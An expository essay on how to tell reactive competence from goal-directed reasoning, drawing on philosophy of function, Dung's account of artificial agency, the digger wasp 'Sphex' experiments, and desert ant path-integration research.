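# Whether machines can represent the purpose of a task, and how reactive competence differs from reasoning

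## What it would mean for a system to represent the purpose of its task

The purpose of a task is the result it is meant to bring about. A person who carries water to a fire usually intends to put it out. Animals and machines often behave successfully without having the result in mind. Philosophers, psychologists and artificial intelligence researchers have tried to explain this difference and how an observer could detect it.

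Suppose a barn with a sprinkler under its roof catches fire. Heat expands the liquid in a small glass bulb that plugs the sprinkler's pipe, the bulb breaks at a set temperature, and water comes out. Nothing in the sprinkler represents the fire being out, so the water keeps running over wet ashes until somebody closes a valve. A farmhand whom the owner has told to put the fire out finds the well dry, runs to the stream instead, and stops when the flames are gone. He can do this without knowing why the owner wants the fire out. The owner's daughter is also carrying buckets, because there are horses inside. When she hears that the horses are out, she remembers that her father planned to pull the barn down in spring anyway, and she stops. The farmhand hears the same news and goes back to the stream for more water.

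The *function* of a behaviour or device is what it is there to do because of evolution, learning or design, whether or not the system represents it. The sprinkler has only a function. The farmhand also has a *goal representation*, an internal state that stands for an outcome and helps select the actions that bring it about. The daughter has both of these and a *grasp of the reason*. She understands why the outcome is worth reaching, so she stops or changes course when it no longer is.

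### Functions and goals

Function is the least demanding of these notions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), philosophers usually still want an account of function to separate real functions from accidental usefulness (noses hold up spectacles, but that is not what noses are for) and to allow for malfunction. On Larry Wright's analysis from the 1970s, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it is there. Sprinklers hang in barns because they put out fires, not because swallows can perch on them. Many later philosophers base this explanation on natural selection, so that a trait's function is what it did for the animal's ancestors. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, instead ground the norms of behaviour in the way an organism maintains itself. The dispute matters less for machines,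 whose functions come mostly from designers and training.

Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, distinguishes three contexts in which biologists speak of goals, and the word means something different in each.

In the mid-twentieth century, the argument was about living processes in general, such as a salmon returning to its home stream, a tadpole turning into a frog, or a body keeping the water content of its blood steady. On one influential view, such a process has a goal if it reaches the same endpoint from different starting points and despite disturbances. Okasha doubts that the things that fit this description form a real class. A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl fits much of it. Behaviour also doesn't settle which endpoint is the goal, and the endpoint may not even exist, as when a salmon heads for a stream that has dried up. He thinks the most promising repair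 is to look for an internal state that represents the endpoint and helps to cause the process.

Researchers on animal minds use "goal-directed" more strictly, for behaviour that comes from something like a belief and a desire. An insect flying towards a light does not qualify. The detours of the Portia spider do not qualify either, although it goes around obstacles to reach its prey, loses sight of the prey on the way, and appears to scan the ground before setting off. Okasha reports that the spider follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of vision, moment by moment, without planning.

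Evolutionary biologists often treat an organism as if it were an agent pursuing survival and offspring. They say, for example, that worker honeybees eat eggs laid by other workers because they "want" the queen's offspring reared instead. Okasha defends this as a useful way of speaking because an organism's traits mostly serve a single end. It fails when they don't, as when a parasitic fluke drives an ant to the tip of a grass blade, where a sheep will eat it. But the bee's "goal" in such an explanation is just the function of its behaviour, and calling it a goal can easily lead people to conclude, without further evidence, that the bee has the queen's offspring in mind.

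A behaviour's function can differ from its goal. Wright's example was freshwater plankton that rise and sink each day. Experiments with artificial lamps indicated that they keep the light around them roughly constant, and Wright took the benefit to be a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha thinks the benefit is more likely escape from predators. On either account, knowing exactly what the plankton respond to would not be enough to know how the response benefits them.

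### Responses and representations

Millikan's *Varieties of Purposive Behavior* offers a theory that covers both notions. For her, a biological purpose is roughly an effect that helped an animal's ancestors often enough to explain why the mechanism that produces it still exists. She argues that nobody can describe behaviour without assuming such a purpose. A mouse running away from a cat may also be running towards a broom and towards London, but only the first description belongs to the study of behaviour, because running from cats kept earlier mice alive. An intentional purpose is a biological purpose that the animal achieves by making and using inner representations of its surroundings or goals.

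Her eyeblink example shows that a response can have a purpose that the animal does not represent. Blinking keeps sand out of the eye, but the animal does not have to think of sand to blink. Now suppose somebody smiles each time you blink, and the smiles gradually make you blink more. Your blink has acquired a new purpose, getting smiles, through learning within your own lifetime, but you still do not blink because you have thought of the smile. So the fact that a system learned a response is no evidence that it represents what the response is for.

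Millikan uses "representation" to mean a model in an abstract, mathematical sense. Changes in the model correspond, by some rule, to changes in the thing it is about, and something uses the model to act appropriately. Her example is the honeybee dance. If the axis of the dance rotates, the direction it indicates for the nectar rotates too, and the bees that watch fly off accordingly. She does not count the dance as a thought because it happens between bees, but she would if the maker of the model, the model and its user were all inside one animal.

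This standard is easy to meet. Millikan allows that the cell in a frog's optic nerve that fires when a fly passes might count as a very elementary representation, inseparably half report and half command. By the same standard, the sprinkler's broken bulb might represent heat. But it would still not represent the fire being out, which is the outcome that matters for the question of purpose.

### Why success does not settle the matter

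A *policy* is the rule by which an agent turns what it observes into an action. The rule may be a short table of cues and responses or a long calculation, so every agent has a policy, however it chooses its actions. *Reactive competence* is succeeding at a task through responses triggered by present or stored cues, without using a representation of the outcome to choose the response. *Reasoning*, in the narrow sense that contrasts with reactive competence, is choosing means based on their expected results.

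Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes the underlying difference in terms that psychology and machine learning share. Under habitual control, a system learns a value for each action in each situation. Under goal-directed control, it represents separately how good the possible outcomes are and how each action affects the chance of getting them, and then combines the two:

expected value of action *a* in situation *s* = sum over outcomes *o* of P(*o* | *a*, *s*) × V(*o*)

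Here P is the probability of an outcome given the action and the situation, and V is the outcome's value. Suppose putting out a fire is worth 10 and leaving it burning is worth 0, and that a hose succeeds nine times in ten and a bucket six times in ten. The calculation gives the hose 9 and the bucket 6, so the system takes the hose. A habitual system with long experience of fires has already stored 9 and 6 for the two actions, so it also takes the hose. An observer would see both systems act the same way and succeed equally often.

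If the fire is instead a campfire keeping a stranded party warm, putting it out is worth −5. The system that calculates now gets −4.5 for the hose, −3 for the bucket, and 0 for leaving the fire alone, so it immediately chooses to leave the fire alone. The habitual system's stored numbers haven't changed, so it still chooses the hose. Only repeated bad results will gradually weaken this habit.

Evolution, training and design all fit responses to the conditions that usually hold, so the difference between reactive competence and reasoning is hardest to see under those conditions. The digger wasp became a well-known case because it repeats its inspection of the burrow when an experimenter interferes, which exposes the difference. The formula also shows that goal-directed control takes V as given and leaves out how a system arrives at it. The farmhand got his V from the owner's order, whereas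 the daughter worked hers out from the horses and could work it out again when they were safe.

### Where to draw the line

Reacting and reasoning differ by degree, and one system can reason in some respects and only react in others. The farmhand chooses the stream over the well because of what he expects to find there, but when the bucket handle burns him he lets go by reflex. Millikan mentions animals that may be unable to hold a fact in mind apart from some use for it, or to represent that something is *not* so, but that might still have simple thoughts.

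In *Human Minds*, Papineau describes a primate that falls just short of reasoning. It shakes apple trees when it is hungry and throws apples at predators when it feels threatened. If a predator appears when there are no apples on the ground, the primate will not shake the tree, because hunger triggers shaking and fear does not. Papineau is willing to say that each disposition, together with its drive, represents a causal fact, namely that shaking produces apples or that throwing apples repels predators. On this view, a reactive creature like this primate may have a fair amount of information about causes and effects, but it has no way to combine that information into a plan.

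Papineau first supposed that animals cannot produce novel behaviour of this sort, but later abandoned the idea. A dog that has heard a bell before each meal will go to the feeding place at the sound of the bell alone, even though neither it nor its ancestors ever gained anything by doing so. Because association alone can produce this behaviour, a new and appropriate action is weaker evidence of reasoning than it seems.

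In *Two kinds of purposive action*, Butterfill sets aside mere responses and distinguishes actions that occur because they are in fact reasonable from actions that occur because the agent takes them to be reasonable. Suppose you see the last bus about to leave and you run. Your running has a purpose, yet you may have no view on whether you hope to reach the door in time or hope that the driver will see you and wait.

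Butterfill's argument starts from a dispute over what makes something an agent's reason. Ashwin buys Sarah lilies to cheer her up, and she likes lilies. Those Butterfill calls Teleologists, including Millikan, hold that her liking lilies is Ashwin's reason because it is a condition under which such an action normally works. Mentalists hold that it is his reason because of what is in his mind. Butterfill thinks each side is right about some actions. Laboratory rats appear to act with a purpose but probably do not consider their reasons as reasons, so the Mentalist cannot account for every purposive action. Tom overtakes recklessly to impress his passenger Ayesha, although he knows that bad driving will not impress her. He acts for a purpose and is irrational by his own standards. The Teleologist cannot account for his action, because on that theory an agent's reasons always favour the action.

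The half of the argument that rests on rats is stronger because experiments support it. Tom is an invented case, and a Teleologist could answer that his overtaking serves some other purpose well, such as making him feel bold. Butterfill's reasons also mostly explain why an act suits its purpose, not why the purpose is worth having. The farmhand could explain why he runs to the stream without knowing why anyone cares about the barn.

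Dung prefers a profile to a line, and scores a system on five dimensions:

- goal-directedness, which in its minimal form means only that the system keeps seeking or maintaining certain states, so that talk of goals helps to predict it (bacteria and chess programs qualify, a pocket calculator does not);
- autonomy, the extent to which it starts its own behaviour and relies on what it has learned;
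- efficacy, the extent to which it affects the world without a human in between;
- planning, which requires a learned sensitivity to steps that are useful only for what they lead to;
- intentionality, or acting for reasons.

On the last of these, Dung proposes that it is enough for a system to have beliefs and to be able to reflect on its reasons as reasons, and to endorse or revise them. Whether anything less would be enough remains open. The other dimensions all presuppose minimal goal-directedness, but beyond that a system can score high on one and low on another. A language model that only returns text, for example, has little or no efficacy, however well it plans. The scheme avoids many disputes over whether something is "really" an agent. But its minimum requirement is easy to meet, because minimal goal-directedness doesn't require an inner state that represents a goal. Only the goal-directed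 control in the formula above requires one.

Hegarty (2025) disputes a neat separation between skill with means and self-awareness, arguing in *Practically Rational Animals* that if animals do work out new means to their ends, they are probably self-conscious too.

### Changing the conditions

Tests of goal representation change something about the situation, because an observer learns little while everything goes as usual. The experimenter can make the outcome unwanted and see whether the agent still works for it, as in psychologists' devaluation tests. The experimenter can also change the means, so that the customary action no longer produces the result and another one does. A third kind of test leaves the goal where it was but moves or removes the familiar cues, to see whether the behaviour follows the goal or the cues. Testing whether the agent grasps the reason for the goal requires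 a different change. The outcome is still available and nobody has told the agent to stop wanting it, but the fact that made it worth having no longer holds, as when the goal is to shut the barn door and the horses are already out. The agent has to work out for itself that the outcome is no longer worth pursuing.

None of this is foolproof. A sprinkler with a second sensor that shuts the valve once the air has cooled would stop when the fire was out, but it would be using two fixed responses instead of one. A change is informative only if nothing in the system's past has given it a ready response, which can be hard to establish for an animal with a long evolutionary history or a network with a very large body of training data. Failure is ambiguous too, because an agent that does represent the outcome may not have noticed the change. Okasha doubts that anyone will find fully explicit behavioural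 criteria and expects that some judgement will always be necessary. Dung points out that with an artificial system, one can also examine the algorithm to see whether it stores values for actions or works them out from their outcomes. This is harder with a large trained network, because nobody wrote the algorithm down.

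## The digger wasp that repeats its inspection

Digger wasps are solitary wasps that nest in the ground and feed their young on other insects. When a female *Sphex*, the best-known kind, is ready to lay, she digs a burrow and catches a cricket. Her sting paralyses the cricket without killing it, so it stays fresh. She drags it home, leaves it at the mouth of the burrow and goes down alone. A few seconds later she comes back up and pulls the cricket in. She lays an egg beside it, closes the burrow and flies off. When the grub hatches, it eats the cricket. The trip down alone looks like an inspection, as if she wanted to make sure nothing was wrong in the burrow before bringing in the food.

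The French naturalist Henri Fabre interfered with this routine in an experiment he published in 1879. While the wasp was underground, he moved the cricket a few inches away. She came up, found it, dragged it back to the entrance and went down alone again, so Fabre moved it again. He did this forty times with one wasp, and she never took the cricket straight in.

### How the wasp became an argument

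*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces how the experiment reached philosophers. The engineer Dean Wooldridge retold it in a popular book about the brain in 1963. He left out Fabre's name and compared the wasp's routine to subroutines stored in a computer. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter quoted Wooldridge in his *Scientific American* column in 1982 and coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for thirty years from 1973. In *Elbow Room* (1984), he used it to express a fear about free will, that people may be sphexish too, only less obviously.

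Millikan wrote in 2004 that the wasp "seems not to understand the purpose of its own activity", and so does not know when she has achieved it. Millikan's general theory of purposes allows a behaviour to have a purpose that the animal does not represent. Carruthers wrote in *On Being Simple Minded* that the wasp appears to have "no conception of the overall goal of the sequence" and no beliefs about what each step contributes to it. In his explanation, the wasp's bodily state sets off an innate series of subroutines. Perception guides each one while it runs, a simple stopping rule ends it, and the wasp does not go back to correct a stage she has finished.

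### What happened when others moved the prey

Fabre's results were mixed. In a second colony of the same species, the wasps went down alone two or three times, then seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in. Some took longer and some were quicker. The next day, in another place, Fabre's trick worked every time. He decided that the quick wasps were exceptions but, as Keijzer points out, did not say why. Fabre rejected evolution and believed that God had created each species along with its behaviour, so the idea of fixed instincts fitted his beliefs.

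George and Elizabeth Peckham, entomologists who accepted Darwin's theory, repeated the test with an American *Sphex* that hunts grasshoppers. On the first day, their wasp went down alone four times and then dragged the grasshopper in. The next day, they again moved the grasshopper four times before she dragged it in, and on the last day she went down seven times first. Wooldridge's likely source, a 1931 popular biology book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, describes Fabre's wasp and the Peckhams' wasp in the same paragraph, but Wooldridge used only the first half, about Fabre's wasp.

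Later biologists worked more systematically. In a study published in 1941, Gerard Baerends found that a small species of *Ammophila*, a genus of digger wasps that hunt caterpillars, repeated the inspection up to twenty times before pulling the caterpillar in. Walter Teschner confirmed that figure in 1959, but a second *Ammophila* species repeated the inspection no more than three or four times. He also tested one wasp of another genus, which went down fifteen times, then came up very fast and grabbed the caterpillar before he could move it.

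Jane Brockmann published the largest of these tests in 1985. She placed the prey at fifteen spots around the burrow, 2 to 8 centimetres from the entrance, in random order. Of 31 wasps, 12 repeated the visit all fifteen times. Ten broke the loop and drew the prey in from one of the wrong spots, five gave up searching for it, and four did not finish for other reasons. When Brockmann retested 14 wasps, four stayed in the loop and five broke out.

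Experiments did find the endless loop in some wasps, but it does not describe digger wasps in general. The story persists anyway. NC State University's *Case Study* on sand wasps, a teaching page, presents Fabre's experiment as a clear illustration of innate behaviour. Keijzer suggests that the story lasts partly because it can support opposing views. Fabre could use it to set insects apart from people, and Wooldridge to argue that human intelligence is mechanical too. Keijzer also suggests that people stop seeing something as an agent once somebody else controls it completely. This is speculative, but it is a reason for caution, because an animal under an experimenter's control may look more mindless than it is.

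### Why a wasp might go back in

The visit may let the wasp turn round as well as check that the burrow is clear. Teschner saw some of his wasps go in head first, turn round inside, come out head first, take hold of the caterpillar and back down with it. A wasp that uses this method needs the visit to face outward before backing in. To skip it, she would have to learn to turn round above ground, as other wasps of the same species already did. Nobody knows which method Fabre's wasps used.

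Brockmann had another explanation. Prey easily gets stuck if the wasp pulls it in backwards, and she thought that repositioning it and re-entering the nest was almost certainly an adaptation to this. Parasites are also common around the nests, so a burrow that was safe a minute ago may not be safe now. Even when no experimenter moves them, caterpillars on sandy slopes often slide away while the wasp is getting ready to pull them in.

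The visit can serve these functions without the wasp representing any of them, so its usefulness does not show that she knows why she makes it.

### Does repetition show that she has no goal?

Suppose someone touches a surgeon's hands after she has scrubbed but before she reaches the operating table. She scrubs again, and she would do it forty times if people kept touching her hands. She knows what scrubbing is for, and she repeats it because each touch contaminates her hands again.

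Whether the wasp is like the surgeon depends on what the visit is for. If she goes down only to look, the fortieth look is probably a waste of time, but if she goes down to turn round, she has to do it every time, because dragging the cricket back leaves her facing the wrong way again. Millikan's remark fits the first case better. The purpose of the whole routine is to get the cricket into the burrow, so she is right to keep working while it lies outside. At most, the test shows that she does not drop a step she could do without, and an animal might represent its goal well and still be bad at finding a shorter way to reach it.

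A better test would make the remaining work pointless, as Fabre did with a related species. He waited until a wasp was sealing a finished burrow, pushed her aside, opened it, and took out the prey with the egg on it. The wasp went in, stayed for a few moments, came out, and sealed the burrow as carefully as before, though there was nothing left in it to protect. Nearly a week later it was still sealed and empty, so she had not been saving it for another egg.

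Carruthers describes a similar failure in an Australian digger wasp that builds a tower over her burrow with a bell on top, which keeps out a smaller parasitic wasp. If an experimenter gradually buries the tower while the wasp is building it, she keeps adding to it until it is high enough. But if the experimenter buries the tower after the wasp has started on the bell, she does not notice, and the bell ends up half on the ground, where it is useless.

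In both cases, finishing one step seems to trigger the next, with no representation of a protected grub to guide the choice. That is good evidence about those steps but weaker evidence about the rest of the animal's behavior. Carruthers, who accepts the story of the endless loop, points out that people sneeze and cough by fixed routines and still have beliefs and desires. He also argues that honeybees have beliefs and desires.

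### Does breaking the loop show that she has one?

The Peckhams called their short paper on the experiment *Instinct or Reason?* A wasp that finally drags the grasshopper straight in could have stopped going down first without any reasoning, though she looks as if she has understood that another inspection is unnecessary. A learned response fades when the reward that used to follow it stops coming, which psychologists call *extinction*. The wasp's visit may be innate, but innate responses can also weaken with repetition.

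A simple model shows how this could end the loop. Suppose that the sight of the cricket at the entrance prompts two responses, going down alone, with a strength of 1, and dragging the cricket in, with a strength of 0.5. The wasp does whichever is stronger. Each time she comes up and the cricket has gone from its place, the first response loses a tenth of its strength. After six failures it stands at

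0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53

so she goes down a seventh time. After the seventh failure it is about 0.48, and she drags the cricket in. If the response lost a fifth of its strength each time, she would go down four times. At 3.5% she would go down twenty times, and at 1.5% she would still be going down after forty.

The model's numbers are invented, but it produces both the stubborn wasps and the quick ones, and nothing in it represents the cricket being in the burrow. If the response recovers overnight, the model also fits the Peckhams' wasp, which needed as many visits on the later days as on the first. We might expect a wasp that had worked out on the first day that she could skip the visit to remember this. But this was only one wasp, and she may have had some reason to start checking again.

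Baerends also explained the wasp's escape from the repetition without appealing to a goal. He thought that an internal state, which he called a *Stimmung* (roughly, a mood), makes some actions available to the animal and rules out others. Drawing in the caterpillar belongs to a low-level state with few available actions, so the wasp repeats herself for a long time before switching to another action in that state.

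One of Teschner's wasps, number 91, is harder to explain in this way. She nested on a steep slope, and six times she turned round and failed to grab her caterpillar fast enough. The seventh time she took it by the middle instead of the front end, dragged it above the opening, and braked it with her legs while she turned. A fading response would not produce this new action, which suited the obstacle. But she may have found it by varying her grip until something worked.

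### Keeping track of several nests

Neither the loop nor the escape from it shows whether the wasp uses what she finds underground. This is easier to test in digger wasps that feed each larva over several days. Baerends and his wife found that a female of the *Ammophila* species they studied leaves one caterpillar with the egg, then works on another nest. A day or more later she visits without food, and then brings one or two caterpillars. After another visit without food, she brings three or more and closes the nest for good.

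The Baerendses replaced natural burrows with plaster ones to change the number of caterpillars inside. The mother wasp adjusted her later deliveries to the size of the larva and the amount of food she had found on her inspection. That inspection affected her deliveries all day and even into the next. Wasps of this same species could repeat their visit twenty times when Baerends moved the caterpillar.

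Oi, Moreno-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing the nesting cycle of a progressive provisioning wasp*, offered paralysed caterpillars to *Ammophila pubescens* females on heaths in Dorset. Just before an inspection, 22 of 25 wasps rejected the caterpillar. Just after one, often less than a minute later, 21 of 25 took it. The researchers concluded that acceptance depends on what the wasp learns inside the nest. This result alone doesn't quite establish that, because they did not vary what the wasps found, and completing the visit might be enough to switch on acceptance. Females starting to dig a burrow also rejected every caterpillar, and 30 of 33 accepted one after the burrow was finished. The plaster nests are better evidence that the nest's contents matter.

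The mothers also have to remember which nest to visit. Jeremy Field, Charlie Savill and William Foster studied this on a Surrey heath for *Memory and the scheduling of parental care in an insect population in the wild* (2025). Females kept up to nine nests at once, and Oi and colleagues give an average of 4.8 across 189 females. They fed their young in order of age. If a mother found a larva dead, she laid a new egg and moved that nest to the end of the feeding order. The University of Exeter, where Field works, reported that only 1.5% of 1,293 food deliveries went to another female's nest, although the nests were mixed together in almost featureless sand. Mothers made more mistakes in the feeding order when they had more young, or when a death had changed the order.

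Field and his co-authors also swapped the first caterpillar for a larger one in some nests, and the mothers waited longer before bringing more. In the university's announcement, Field said that the wasps remember what they fed their young as well as where and when. But the paper's abstract, which appears in Neuroscience News' *Wasp Mothers Juggle Nests with Memory That Rivals Human Scheduling*, attributes the delay to the mothers checking the larva's needs again rather than to memory of the first meal. The mothers relied on memory when opening the nest would expose the young to parasites, and checked again when the risk was lower.

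Not every wasp adjusts like this. A 2025 review, *Role specialization and reproductive division of labour at the origin of eusociality*, describes a solitary species whose mothers seemed to give each of their young a fixed amount of food without assessing how much was already there.

The *Ammophila* mothers clearly store information about several nests and use it later, which is far more than the story of the endless loop suggests. But a few rules could produce most of this behaviour: feed the oldest larva that is due for a meal, replace a dead one with a new egg, and start another nest if the others have enough food. Following these rules takes a good memory, but the wasp does not have to represent a full-grown larva or anything else that the feeding leads to. Responding to stored cues is still reactive competence, however many there are. Field said that a person would manage the same schedule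 by thinking back over what they had done, and that nobody yet knows how the wasps do it.

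## Desert ants: finding home by adding up distances and directions

Biologists know far more about how desert ants find their nests than about how digger wasps do. *Cataglyphis fortis* lives on the salt pans of Tunisia, which are flat and have almost no landmarks. Each worker searches alone for insects that have died in the heat. She may wander more than a hundred metres before she finds one. Then she runs home in a nearly straight line, often over ground she has never crossed, to a hole too small to see from a distance.

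She does this by *path integration*, keeping a running sum of the distances and directions she has travelled. The sum gives her the direct distance and direction back to her starting point, which is called her *home vector*. Sailors have long used the same method, which they call dead reckoning.

### Keeping the sum

The ant takes her direction mainly from the sky. She can see both the sun and the pattern of polarised skylight, which depends on the sun's position. She measures distance mainly by her steps. Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf showed this by fitting some ants with stilts and shortening the legs of others. On the way home, the ants on stilts ran too far and those with shortened legs stopped too soon. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) lists further aids, including the wind, the earth's magnetic field and the flow of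 the ground past the ant's eyes.

When a desert ant walks over a hill, it adds up the flat distance beneath its path rather than the longer distance it walks. Grah, Wehner and Ronacher (2007), in *Desert ants do not acquire and use a three-dimensional global vector*, tested whether the ants also record height. They trained ants to a feeder on level ground, then released them at the raised end of a channel, so the way home began with a descent. At the nest's position, the channel led up a ramp. If their home vector included height, the ants should have climbed the ramp to get back to the right level, but they did not make up for the descent.

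The sum itself is simple. Write the ant's position as metres east and metres north of the nest. With each short stretch she walks,

new position = old position + latest stretch

Suppose she walks 30 m east and then 40 m north, and finds a dead beetle. Her position is (30, 40), so her home vector is (−30, −40), or 30 m west and 40 m south. Its length is

√(30² + 40²) = 50 m

and it points south-west. If she had wandered for 200 m and ended up in the same spot, the home vector would be the same. She doesn't have to remember the path, only the total.

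*The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation* (Le Moël, Stone and colleagues, 2019) models how an insect's brain could hold such a total, based on the known wiring of a region called the central complex. In the model, activity across two sets of eight columns of cells forms a wave. The position of the wave's peak gives the direction, and its height gives the distance.

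As the ant runs home, her steps bring the vector down to zero. Small errors add up over a journey, so at zero she is usually near the nest but not at it. She then begins a systematic search. *A simple mathematical model using centred loops and random perturbations* (Waldner and Merkle, 2018) describes how she runs a loop, comes back to where she started, runs another in a different direction, and gradually makes the loops bigger. She therefore spends most of her time where the nest is most likely to be. After a long foraging trip, when the errors are larger, she searches more widely.

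The ant keeps updating the sum as she searches, so she can return to the centre after each loop. The sum resets to zero only once she is inside the nest. She also keeps a copy of the vector in long-term memory, and days later she can reverse it to walk back to the food.

### Carrying the ant

The sum includes only the ant's own walking. Suppose an experimenter picks up the ant with the beetle, carries her 20 m east and puts her down on unfamiliar ground. She is now at (50, 40), but her home vector is still (−30, −40). She follows it to (20, 0) and starts searching there, 20 m east of the nest. *The internal maps of insects* (Webb, 2019) describes this as a fairly direct way to read the ant's stored vector, because the spot where she starts searching shows how far and in what direction she expected to go.

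In 2006, Markus Knaden and Rüdiger Wehner caught 15 ants at a feeder 8 m south of their nest and released them less than 2 cm from the nest entrance. The usual smell and landmarks were there, and nestmates were hurrying in and out. The ants still ran about 8 m north, as they would have done from the feeder, and searched for the nest there. One stumbled into the nest entrance but hurried out again.

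Knaden and Wehner then forced ants from the feeder into the nest. Of 20 ants, 17 came out again within six hours and headed for the feeder, so being inside had reset the sum. The researchers kept another 20 ants for five minutes in small dark cages in the entrance, where the ants could touch their nestmates with their antennae. When the cages opened, 16 ran off along the old vector, so waiting in the entrance had not reset their sum.

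Andel and Wehner (2004), in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis*, made ants run away from home by a different method. They had ants follow a familiar row of landmarks from the feeder to the nest, then carried them back to the feeder to repeat the run. Suppose the nest is 10 m south of the feeder. After one run, the ant's sum is zero. Being carried back does not change it, so after a second run the sum puts her 10 m south of the nest, and she sets off north to get home. Andel and Wehner concluded that the ants followed the current sum and had no stored knowledge of the layout, such as that the nest is always south of the feeder.

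These results suggest that the ant has only a distance and a direction to run, and no idea of home, but she may also have good reason to distrust a nest in the wrong place. All *Cataglyphis fortis* nests give off carbon dioxide, which attracts homing ants, and the residents kill strangers. Spehr, Eschenhagen and Knaden (2026), in *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants*, released ants half a metre downwind of their own nest. Over 90% ignored the carbon dioxide plume when they still had 10 m of their home vector to run, but 97% followed it to the nest when they had already run the vector off. An ant that did have an idea of home might also ignore the plume if she was sure that home was still 10 m away.

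Whether an ant follows the plume depends on more than the length of her vector. Spehr and colleagues let some ants run off their vector and then search until they were 10 m from the centre of the search. These ants also had a 10 m vector, but 70% followed the plume. When the nest was a stranger's instead of their own, a third of such ants went in, and the residents attacked them. The researchers do not know whether an ant keeps separate vectors for homing and searching, or a single vector whose effect depends on which she is doing.

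Ants also remember what their nest looks like. They build a small hill around the entrance. In *How the desert ant Cataglyphis fortis uses its nest hill for homing*, Jiang and Knaden (2026) caught ants 2.75 m from home and released them at the same distance and in the same direction from another colony's nest, so that the home vector pointed at the wrong nest. All the ants went up to the hill when it was about the size of their own, though by a more winding path than usual, but many turned away when it was a different size. Of 22 ants whose own nest had no hill, only one reached the foot of another colony's hill.

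So the ant knows more about her nest than how far away it is. But this knowledge may be in separate pieces. The vector brings her near, the sight of the right hill lets her approach, and some cue at the entrance lets her go in. Matthew Collett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about routes in *Do familiar landmarks reset the global path integration system of desert ants?* (2003). Landmarks seem to guide an ant's next move without giving her position relative to the nest.

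### A shortcut between two feeders

Many researchers have treated new shortcuts as the best evidence that an animal has a *cognitive map*, a stored representation of where places are relative to one another that it can use from any of them. If an animal has travelled from its nest to A and from its nest to B, but never between A and B, then going straight from A to B seems to require knowing where B is relative to A.

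Voegeli and colleagues tested this in 2005 on a Tunisian salt pan and published the full results in 2024. They connected a nest to narrow aluminium channels with plain grey walls. An ant inside could see a strip of sky but no landmarks. Feeder A was 4.5 m along one channel, and feeder B was 5.7 m along another that ran at 45 degrees to the first. Each ant made four trips to A, four to B, and two more to A.

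For the test, the researchers removed both feeders and opened a new channel at A that ran in two directions, one of them towards B. An ant that found nothing at A soon wandered into this channel and ran back and forth, and the researchers recorded its first ten turning points. Of 60 ants, 40 made their first turn on B's side. If the ants had chosen sides at random, a result this favourable to B would occur less than once in a hundred experiments. Of another 17 ants, which knew only feeder A, eight turned first on the left and nine on the right. The 60 ants also spent more of their search on B's side, first looking around A and then moving further and further towards B.

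The ants' mistakes are the best evidence that they were using vectors. An ant that can see only a strip of sky misjudges her direction by an amount that depends on the time of day and the direction of the channel. The researchers used earlier measurements of these errors to calculate how far apart the feeders should have seemed. When B was on the left, the true distance of 4.1 m should have seemed like 2.3 m at 12:15 and 5.6 m two hours later. The ants' searches peaked closer to where B should have seemed to be than to where it was. An ant following a smell from B's position would have had no reason to make these errors.

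The shortcut follows from the two vectors by subtraction. Put the nest at (0, 0) and measure positions as metres to the right and metres ahead. Then A is at (0, 4.5). If B is on the right, it is at (4.03, 4.03), because 5.7 × cos 45° ≈ 4.03. The way from A to B is

B − A = (4.03, 4.03) − (0, 4.5) = (4.03, −0.47)

and its length is √(4.03² + 0.47²) ≈ 4.1 m.

The ant can go straight from A to B without a map or any stored record of how the two feeders are related. She doesn't need to remember where A is either, because she has just walked there and her running sum already stands at (0, 4.5). When she gives up on A, she recalls the stored vector for B and walks in whatever direction brings her sum closer to it, until the two match and she is at B.

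Voegeli and colleagues considered whether the ant might subtract one stored vector from the other, without using her running sum. They think this less likely because, as far as anyone knows, the sum resets only inside the nest, so it is still available at A. They hesitate even to say that the ants have a "vector map", since the stored vectors seem to start only from the nest. An ant with a map would also have gone towards B, so their results do not rule out a map, but they do show that a shortcut is poor evidence for one.

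### A model with no map in it

*No Need for a Cognitive Map* (Cruse and Wehner, 2011) had already presented a simulated ant that takes this shortcut. It has a path integrator, a stored vector for each feeder, and separate landmark memories, each of which gives a walking direction when its landmark appears. The memories cannot exchange information. A small network of "motivation" units controls which memories can act, depending on whether the ant is going out or coming home and which feeder it is heading for. The active memories then compete to set the direction, and usually one wins.

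When the simulated ant reaches feeder A and finds no food, the unit for A weakens and the unit for B takes over. The path integrator then steers the agent to B as described above. The program cannot subtract one stored feeder vector from another, and it does not combine the vectors and landmarks into a single map of the terrain. Cruse and Wehner also used the model to reproduce honeybee flights that other researchers had explained by a map.

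They argue that if such a system is enough, there is no need to suppose a more complicated one. This is a reasonable starting point, but a program that behaves like an ant may still work differently from an ant. They also switched the program's memories on and off by hand, so it does not explain how an ant learns them.

Cruse and Wehner therefore proposed a test in which the two explanations make different predictions. Catch an ant as she leaves the nest, when her sum is zero, and carry her to A. If there is no food there, an ant with a map can recognise A and work out the way to B. An ant like the simulated one will recall B's vector and run it off from the wrong starting point. With the feeders in the channels, she would end up at

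A + B = (0, 4.5) + (4.03, 4.03) = (4.03, 8.53)

which is 4.5 m beyond B. The error is always the distance from the nest to A, because that is the part of the journey she did not walk.

Voegeli and colleagues describe a similar test, with distinctive landmarks around both feeders so that an ant could tell where she was. They write that nobody has yet done it under well-controlled conditions. In preliminary, unpublished experiments, *Cataglyphis fortis* ants showed no sign that they could use the relation between the two feeders, which favours the model without a map.

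### Whether the vector represents anything

Cruse and Wehner's simulated ant has a record of its position relative to the nest, but no map. Only the path integrator can use this record. Philosophers disagree about whether such a record represents where home is.

Lande (2017), in *O Ant, Where Art Thou?*, draws on the philosopher Tyler Burge to argue that an ant may not need any idea of where its nest is to get home. As a child, Lande once got lost in a large store, walked in a straight line until he came to a wall, and followed the wall to the entrance. The method was reliable, even though he had no idea where the entrance was. The ant's method is more direct. It keeps track of the stress on its joints and the way polarised light falls on its eyes. To get home, it turns until the light falls the right way, walks until its joints have had enough stress, and starts circling.

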